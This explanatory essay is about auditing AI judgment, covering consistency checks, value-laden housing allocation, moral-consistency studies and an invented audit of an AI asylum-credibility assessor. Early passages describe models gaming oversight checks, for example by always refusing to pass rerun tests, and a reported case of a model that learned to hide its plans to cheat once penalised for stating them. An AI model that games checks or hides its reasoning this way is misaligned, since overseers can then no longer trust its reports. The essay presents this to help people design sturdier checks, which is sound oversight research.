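Training weakens a check most when the check is easy to pass without judging better. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to fit a rule, consistency improved most for negation, second most for paraphrase, and least for a rule that ties an event's probability to its probabilities if another event does or doesn't happen. Negation and paraphrase were also poor guides to accuracy on the news questions.

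By the same reasoning, several checks on an asylum model would quickly become less useful. A model can pass repeat tests by always refusing, and it can pass coverage tests that count mentions by listing every document. Checks on stated reasons are especially vulnerable, because training can change what a model writes without changing what drives its verdict. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them.

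Tests that use planted evidence, or pairs of relevant and irrelevant changes, should remain more reliable, since a model has to respond to the file's contents. But they too become less reliable if they are predictable, because a model trained on hundreds of planted passport stamps will learn to look for passport stamps.

Wen's results show that training for coherence can improve a model, so a developer may not want to keep every check out of training. The developer can train on some checks and leave others to the overseer. Gains on trained rules often don't carry over to other rules, as earlier sections described, so the overseer can use the held-out checks to see whether the model has improved generally or only on the rules it was trained on. The best checks to hold out are those that have tracked accuracy most closely, such as the conditional rule for forecasts.

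The overseer must also keep the check results from influencing development. If a developer builds 20 versions of a model and releases whichever does best on the held-out checks, the checks have shaped the model almost as if it had trained on them. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary keep writing new checks that it expects the model to fail. After each round of training, the overseer should also use cases with known answers to test whether passing the checks still predicts accuracy.

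## Judgments that turn on values

Researchers can't test a check against correct answers if the question has none. Suppose a housing service has one vacant flat. A man with a serious illness has slept outside for six years. A mother and her son lost their home last month, and the flat would probably spare them years of homelessness. No fact settles whether the service should put the worst off first or those who would gain most, as with the homeless households in St. Louis.

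A model picks the man when his file comes first and the mother when hers does. This contradiction shows that the model isn't applying one standard, because neither priority depends on the order of the files, but it can't prove that either verdict is wrong if the question has no correct answer. The service also can't justify both verdicts to the people affected. It can tell the mother that the man's need was greater only if it would have said the same had her file come first.

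The other checks change too, some more than others:

| Check | What it shows if there may be no correct answer |
|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | Whether the judgment used the facts that matter under the chosen standard |
| Faithfulness | Which value drove the verdict |
| Internal coherence | Whether everything the model says about one case could follow from one standard |
| Consistency across cases | Whether everyone faces the same standard |
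| Irrelevant factors | Whether something outside the standard moves the verdict (whether sympathy is outside it remains disputed) |
| Comparison of several judges | How far the judges share values |

Comparing judges loses the most usefulness when a judgment depends on values. Dawid and Skene's method would still give each judge an accuracy score, but the score would measure only how closely that judge's values match the others'. Factual questions within the case, such as how ill the man is, still have right answers, so an overseer should check those separately.

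### Why inconsistency might matter

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They still treat inconsistency as a sign of error, as Dworkin does in hard legal cases, and they hold that two models that disagree about the flat can't both be right.

Others object to inconsistency because it is unfair, without assuming that moral facts exist. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that moral claims prescribe conduct rather than describe facts, but he still held that anyone who calls an act wrong must say the same of every act like it in the relevant respects. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, point out that the main ethical traditions all presuppose some consistency: impartial rules in deontology, a stable ranking of outcomes in consequentialism and a steady character in virtue ethics. On the fairness view, the mother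 has a complaint if she lost the flat because of the order of the files, even if giving it to the man was acceptable. The complaint is weaker when one person asks a chatbot about two private dilemmas, because nobody else has been treated better.

Pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin believe that there are several genuine values and no common scale for weighing them. They expect principled people to differ, and they think some options are incomparable, as the legal and musical careers in Joseph Raz's example may be. A pluralist needn't see an error when a judge prefers law one day and music the next. But two choices that are each defensible can together leave someone worse off, as when a person turns down a pay rise in law to take up music, then returns to the same legal career without the rise. Even a pluralist overseer should therefore check sequences of verdicts, and should fail a model that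 ranks a claim below a plainly weaker version of itself.

All of them would fail a model whose verdict depends on the order of the files. They differ over what to conclude when two models that are each consistent disagree with each other.

### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a way of reasoning about values that doesn't need known answers. People start from their considered judgments, those they make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. They look for principles that would explain those judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other, and they repeat this until the two fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. It is provisional, because a new case can reveal another conflict.

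An overseer could hold a model to this process. The model decides 50 housing cases, states its principle and applies it to 50 new cases in a fresh conversation. Suppose its principle is that the most vulnerable household comes first, but the model passes over a very ill man because he is about to enter hospital for several months. The model has to change that verdict or amend the principle, for instance to cover only people who could use the flat now. The overseer then checks that the amended principle still fits the earlier cases and predicts the next ones, because a model that needs a new exception for every case doesn't have a principle.

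Rawls excluded judgments that people make when they are frightened or stand to gain. The nearest equivalent for a model is to exclude verdicts that change with the order of the files or the wording of the question.

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making beliefs fit together doesn't justify them if they had no credibility to begin with. A model might start from the view that people who drink deserve less help. It could adopt the principle that housing should reward responsibility, revise the few verdicts that conflict with it, and reach equilibrium with its prejudice intact. Rawls wanted people to consider rival principles and the arguments for them as well, and Norman Daniels added background theories, which here might include research on the causes of addiction. These additions create more opportunities to expose a prejudice. But a model could reject each rival because it conflicts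 with the prejudice, so the overseer should choose the rivals and ask people who disagree with the model to argue for them.

### How steady models' values are

The process also needs verdicts that are stable enough to start from. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. They also gave some of the questions to 165 people, and found that the larger models were at least as consistent as the people. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means switching completely between yes and no, people averaged 0.29 on related questions and Llama 3 averaged 0.19. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0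 on women's rights.

The comparison may make the models look more consistent than they are, because the researchers used the models' probabilities but people's actual choices. A model that assigns 50% to yes and 50% to no on every question gets a perfect score of 0, whereas a person who is equally torn has to choose and may choose differently next time. Related questions can also deserve different answers, since someone can think euthanasia is moral and still oppose legalising it. Moore and colleagues regard consistency as necessary but not sufficient, because a model could be consistent about the wrong values.

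Simple rewording now has little effect on models' moral verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that they gave the same verdict on both wordings of a dilemma 90% to 100% of the time, though it used only ten pairs. Nokhiz and colleagues found much more inconsistency when they told three small models to follow a particular ethical school and framed each scenario in three ways. The share of contradictory pairs of answers ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the school and scenario. But the framings raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of those answers may have been reasonable replies to different questions.

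A model's answer can also depend on which option the question proposes. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer no both when asked whether to leave the meeting and help, and when asked whether to stay in the meeting rather than help. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with people. The first study used 22 realistic dilemmas and 285 Americans, and two more studies had 474 and 491 people. Most of the models leaned toward "no" in moral dilemmas, while people did not. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

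The lean toward "no" is a fault on any view of morality, because it reverses the advice when only the question's wording has changed. The preference for inaction is harder to classify, because many deontologists think causing harm is worse than allowing it, so the preference could be principled. But *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting broke a moral rule, which weakens that defence.

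Surveys of models' cultural values are sensitive to format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than a standard deviation of the differences between countries. A finding that a model thinks more like Germans than Japanese could therefore be due to the questionnaire's format.

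Khan and colleagues also re-examined a report that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. They had it compare every pair of 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose the neutral midpoint every time on a five-point scale. GPT-4o may still have a preference, since training may have taught it that the midpoint is the safe answer. But its forced choices may only show how it breaks ties, rather than a deep preference. If a housing service has one flat and must give it to somebody, even a tie-breaking habit could decide who gets it, so an overseer should test the format that the model will use at work.

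A model's judgment of who is to blame can depend more on how a story is narrated than on its small details. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models assign blame in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range expected from rerunning the models. Retelling the same conflict in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a first-person account gives the reader reason to allow for the narrator's bias. The effect of the instructions is harder to defend. Verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time across formats that all asked for a fixed verdict but differed in details such as whether the explanation came first.

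Training can improve one kind of consistency and leave another almost unchanged. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma 4 model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged better. Before training, swapping the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas. After training, it changed 6.6%. But when the model was given each side's account of a quarrel, it still backed both narrators 44.0% of the time, down from 45.3%. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

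The researchers conclude that consistent judgments are not necessarily valid. But an AI that sides with whichever party tells the story of a quarrel is being inconsistent, and an overseer can detect this without knowing who was right by giving the AI each party's account. Reordering the options would not reveal the inconsistency.

### Approval of a justification

An overseer who has no correct answers to check against might ask people whether a model's justifications seem good. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a Google DeepMind co-author, examined how people rate such justifications. Thirty people and two old GPT-3.5 models gave verdicts and reasons on 60 scenarios. Another 230 people then guessed whether a human or a machine had written each answer, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the reasons. They guessed correctly 64% of the time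 for the older model and 71% for the newer one.

In dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, raters agreed with the machines' answers more than with people's, although the preference was clear only for the newer model. Across all the scenarios, they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whoever had written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But the researchers didn't assign the labels at random, so raters may also have guessed "machine" because they disliked an answer.

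The preference for the machine's answers may also reflect agreement with its verdicts rather than better reasoning. The agreement score combined the verdict with the reasons, and the newer model endorsed fewer sacrifices than people did in these dilemmas. Raters tended to disagree with answers that used words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", and to agree with answers that used "murder". The score therefore partly measured whether raters shared the writer's values.

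Approval is a poor check on how a model reaches its verdicts, because a rater who reads one persuasive justification can't tell whether those reasons produced the verdict or whether the model would apply them to the next person. Seeking approval may even cause faults. In their last study, Cheung and colleagues found both the bias toward answering "no" and the preference for inaction in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but neither in the version without chatbot training. Maier told Dolan that users' ratings of a model's answers aren't enough to detect such biases. It makes more sense to ask people whether they accept a standard before they see whom it favours.

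### Two steady models, opposite verdicts

Suppose the housing service tries two models. Model A says that the flat should go to the household in greatest need, and Model B says that it should go to the one that would gain most. The overseer runs each version of the files 100 times. These invented figures show how often each model chooses the man:

| Version of the files | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
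| Original | 98% | 3% |
| Order reversed | 98% | 3% |
| The man is healthy and lost his home last week | 6% | 2% |
| The family can move in with relatives next week | 99% | 94% |

Model A changes its verdict when the man's need falls, and Model B changes its verdict when the family's likely gain falls, as their stated reasons predict. Both also address the evidence, avoid contradictions and treat similar households the same way, so both pass every check.

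The overseer has learned which standard each model applies and that each will probably apply it to the next household. The checks can't show which standard is better. A realist will say that at least one model is wrong, and a pluralist may say that neither is. A third model's vote would only add that model's values. Alternating between the first two models would be worse than using either one, because who gets the flat would then depend on which model happened to read the file.

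The overseer can still show how the choice between the two models affects people by running both on 1,000 past cases. If the models agree on 780, the overseer can look at the other 220 to see who would gain and who would lose. Model A might house more single men who have been homeless for years, while Model B might house more families.

Whoever has legal authority over the service and answers to the public for it, such as an elected council, should make the choice after hearing from homeless people and caseworkers. If a statute already sets the priority, the council has to follow it. The overseer's job is to judge whether the models are reliable, not to choose between values. The company that trained the model shouldn't make the choice by default either. This could happen if a council picks a model on price without knowing that it is also picking a housing priority, because models from different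 companies behave differently. The Decoder reports that in a test of 100 ethical dilemmas, Claude refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked.

If the council can't rank the two priorities, it can still rationally choose one arbitrarily, as long as it does so openly and applies the choice to everyone. If it puts the greatest need first, for example, the overseer can from then on count an error each time Model B prefers a less needy household.

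## A worked audit of credibility findings

Unlike the choice between two housing priorities, the question of whether an asylum applicant is telling the truth has a correct answer, but officials can seldom find it out. American law responds by regulating what judges may consider. The REAL ID Act of 2005 tells them to weigh all the circumstances, and Judge Bress (2025), in *Ani v. Bondi*, quotes its list of factors:

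- the applicant's demeanour, candour and responsiveness
- how plausible the account is in itself
- whether the applicant's written and oral statements agree, given the circumstances in which they were made
- whether each statement is internally consistent
- whether the statements fit the other evidence, including State Department reports on the country
- any inaccuracy or falsehood, even one that doesn't go to the heart of the claim
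- any other relevant factor

The asylum model's complaint about the five-week delay falls under plausibility. Demeanour is mostly beyond a model that reads only transcripts.

The Ninth Circuit (2013), the federal appeals court for the western states, requires an immigration judge who disbelieves an applicant to give "specific and cogent reasons". It sets no fixed number of inconsistencies that justifies disbelief. A typing error alone is never enough, but one serious lie can be. The court upheld a finding against Ani, a Nigerian applicant who had committed marriage fraud, although the immigration judge found much of his testimony about persecution believable.

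In *Kumar v. Garland* (2021), the Ninth Circuit went through the agency's reasons for disbelieving Bhupinder Kumar, who said that police and political opponents in India had beaten him four times. The agency saw a contradiction between his saying that attackers beat his arms and legs and his saying that they beat him all over. It also held against him that a party leader's letter confirmed only three of the beatings, and it guessed that a half-hour beating would have left worse injuries. The court rejected these points. Only Kumar's flat manner and an ambiguous discrepancy about a bribe remained, so the court told the agency to decide whether they were enough.

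The Supreme Court has shown how little such review can settle. Ming Dai, a Chinese citizen, testified that officials had forced his wife to have an abortion and that police had broken his ribs. He hadn't disclosed that his wife and daughter had since visited the United States and chosen to go back. Asked for the "real story", he said that his daughter had returned for school and his wife for her job and her father, and that he had stayed because he had no job in China. The immigration judge refused asylum without expressly finding him untruthful, so the Ninth Circuit treated his testimony as true.

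Justice Gorsuch (2021) rejected that approach for a unanimous court in *Garland v. Ming Dai*. The agency's findings of fact stand "unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary". The agency needn't use any particular words, as long as a court can make out its reasons. Under this test, two immigration judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same testimony and a court could uphold both. In March 2026 the Supreme Court extended the same deference to whether the facts amount to persecution, according to The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026).

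### Inconsistent witnesses and inconsistent judges

If a model gives two different verdicts on the same file, one of them must be wrong, because the model read the same words both times. This is much stronger evidence about the model than a difference between an applicant's two interviews is about the applicant. The applicant had to rely on memory, so a contradiction shows that one detail is wrong but not that she lied.

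Asylum officials often look for contradictions. *Untested assumptions* reports that this was the most common rule of thumb in a study of members of Sweden's Migration Board. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) tested the assumption behind this rule in *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* by interviewing 39 Kosovan and Bosnian refugees twice, three to 32 weeks apart. Britain had already let the refugees stay as part of group programmes, so they had no obvious reason to lie. Each time, they answered the same 15 questions about a traumatic event and similar questions about an ordinary one.

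Every refugee's account changed. On average, the number of changed or added details was 32% of the number of details in the first interview. One man first said that military police had "slapped around" his group and later that they had "badly beaten" it. Peripheral details changed more than central ones. Longer gaps between interviews were associated with more discrepancies (a correlation of 0.70), but only among refugees with severe post-traumatic stress. The researchers hadn't predicted this result and the sample was small, so it needs confirming. The study also had no comparison group of liars, so it can't show whether liars contradict themselves more.

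The kind of inconsistency also matters. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment in which Gilbert and Fisher could check what witnesses recalled. Details given in both interviews were accurate 95% of the time, compared with 87% for details given only in the second and 49% for contradictory details. An assessor who treats a new detail as a contradiction therefore treats fairly good evidence as bad.

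### Detecting lies when the truth is known

People are barely better than chance at detecting lies. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo put average accuracy at about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Professional experience, such as police work, makes no significant difference, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025).

Software built for the task has done better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models and estimated their accuracy at 74.4% when half the statements are lies. Large language models, which researchers mostly used without further training, did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical models. Accuracy fell by nearly five points when researchers tested a model on a dataset it hadn't been trained on.

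Even 74% may be too high an estimate for asylum claims. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and 42% concerned fake reviews. Some reports took their labels from court decisions or other people's impressions, so their models may have learned to predict whom people disbelieve rather than who is lying.

A system with 74% accuracy would also make many false accusations. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants are truthful, and the system correctly judges 74% of the truthful applicants and 74% of the liars. It would accuse 208 truthful people and 148 liars, so most of its accusations would be false.

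Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements from hotel reviews, court trials, interviews about cheating and opinions of friends. The models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people. The researchers gave the models the principles of seven theories of deception in turn. Accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59% across the theories, but the share of statements that the models called truthful ranged from 32%, under a theory that liars avoid details others could verify, to 88%, under one that people are honest by default.

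The theories changed how often the models judged people to be truthful but had little effect on how well they distinguished lies from truth. An agency that writes a model's instructions could therefore greatly change how many applicants the model finds not credible without making its judgments much more or less accurate.

### An invented audit of 200 files

The following audit is made up, including its numbers and margins of error. An agency uses an AI assessor that reads each asylum file, finds the applicant credible or not credible, and writes an opinion. The overseer draws 200 files at random from the past year and sets a limit for each check before seeing any results.

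The last three checks use 20 runs of each version of a file, with each run in a fresh conversation. On the original files, the assessor finds the applicant credible in 56% of runs. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, and a check passes only if its whole range is within the limit.

| Check | What the overseer does | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by side | Has lawyers list the material evidence, then marks what each opinion engages with | 74% of evidence against applicants and 55% of evidence for them, a gap of 19 points (14 to 24) | Gap of 10 points | Fail |
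| Cue test on the reasons | Adds an official's note saying "doubtful" to each file, then reads the opinions that turned against the applicant | 4 of 38 mention the note, or 11% (3% to 25%) | At least 80% | Fail |
| Coherence questions | Asks separately how likely the account is to be substantially true, and how likely it is not to be | Totals miss 100% by over 10 points in 9 files, or 4.5% (2% to 8%) | 10% of files | Pass |
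| Reruns | Compares runs of the same file | Two runs disagree 7% of the time (5% to 9%) | 10% | Pass |
| Ordered pairs | Adds a later statement that clears up a weak point, with a document confirming it | Credible findings fall by 7 points (4 to 10) | No fall | Fail |
| Irrelevant detail | Changes "interview in English" on the cover sheet to "interview through an interpreter" | Credible findings fall by 1 point (a fall of 3 to a rise of 1) | 4 points either way | Pass |

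The coverage range treats each file, not each piece of evidence, as one observation, because an opinion that ignores one favourable document is likely to ignore others. The overseer therefore learns less from 2,400 pieces of evidence in 200 files than from 2,400 unrelated pieces.

For the cue test, the overseer runs each file once with the note and once without. Chance alone would turn about seven verdicts against applicants, so the note accounts for about 31 of the 38 that turned. At most four of those opinions mention the note, so about 27 applicants lost because of a note that their opinions don't mention.

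The overseer tests the effect of using an interpreter because *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 penalised applicants for this more heavily than people did when choosing which immigrants to admit. A careful assessor might excuse a discrepancy that an interpreter could have caused, but has no reason to trust an applicant less for needing one.

### Reading the results together

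The coverage and ordered-pair checks failed for the same reason. The lawyers reread the opinions and find that the assessor often calls a detail a contradiction just because it first appears in a later interview. Many applicants explain weak points only when someone asks, so much of the evidence in their favour appears late. The assessor notes that this evidence is new but doesn't consider what it shows, which lowers coverage. When the overseer adds a helpful statement to a file, the assessor counts that against the applicant too, so the ordered-pair check fails.

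The overseer tests this explanation by adding an instruction that a new detail counts as a contradiction only if it conflicts with something the applicant said before. On 200 fresh files, the coverage gap falls to 4 points (−1 to 9), and the helpful statement raises credible findings by 4 points (1 to 7). Because one change fixed both failures, the overseer should count them as one fault. If either failure alone would multiply the odds that the assessor is unsound by four, treating the two as independent would multiply those odds by 16, when the evidence supports little more than four.

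The new instruction doesn't change the note's effect, so the note is a separate fault. The agency can remove officials' notes from the files, but something else might also be influencing verdicts without being mentioned. Under Ming Dai, a court would probably uphold such a refusal, because the opinion gives specific reasons drawn from the record.

The rerun check passed on average but failed badly for applicants with diagnosed post-traumatic stress whose interviews were more than six months apart. The overseer had decided in advance to look at this group separately because of the study by Herlihy and colleagues.

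| Applicants | Files | How often two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress and a long gap | 25 | 35% (29% to 41%) |
| Everyone else | 175 | 3% (2% to 4%) |
| All | 200 | 7% (5% to 9%) |

If an assessor gives one verdict in 77% of runs and the opposite in 23%, two runs on the same file will disagree about 35% of the time. So at least about 22% of the verdicts for this group are wrong, regardless of which applicants are telling the truth. The average hid this because the group makes up only an eighth of the files. The new instruction helps a little, but two runs still disagree 28% of the time (21% to 35%) for this group.

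The difference is unlikely to be due to luck, because it is so large and the overseer chose the group beforehand. If the overseer had searched through dozens of groups after seeing the results, one might have looked bad by chance.

### Choosing a remedy

A case should **go back for a fresh decision** if its opinion contains a fault that could have changed the result and the agency can correct the cause. The court did this for Kumar. In the invented audit, this remedy suits past refusals that relied on treating a new detail as a contradiction. Before the new run, the agency should correct the instruction and remove any officials' notes and the old opinion from the assessor's input. Otherwise the assessor may repeat its mistake.

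A case should go to a person if repeated runs give different verdicts, or if the verdict depends on a discrepancy that nobody has asked the applicant about. Officials probably can't detect lies much better than the assessor can, but they can look for more evidence and ask the applicant to explain. Officials should form their own view before seeing the assessor's. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an accurate lie detector less accurate, and others in which people relied too much on a machine's advice.

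The agency should **restrict the system to cases where it is stable** if the failures occur only in a group that the agency can identify before any verdict, and the results for everyone else are within the limits. The rerun results justify not using the assessor for traumatised applicants with long gaps between interviews, but they don't show that it is accurate for the other 175.

**Withdrawing the system** is justified if a serious failure affects applicants generally and the agency can't repair it. For example, suppose the overseer removed the officials' notes and repeated the cue test with other irrelevant hints. If those hints also changed many verdicts and the opinions still didn't mention them, the agency couldn't tell applicants why it had refused them. Withdrawal would also be justified if an equally defensible wording of the instructions moved the share of applicants found credible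 from 32% to 88%, as the theories did in Markowitz and Levine's experiment. The claims would then go back to officials, whose grant rates varied greatly in *Refugee Roulette*, so the agency should check their decisions for the same faults.
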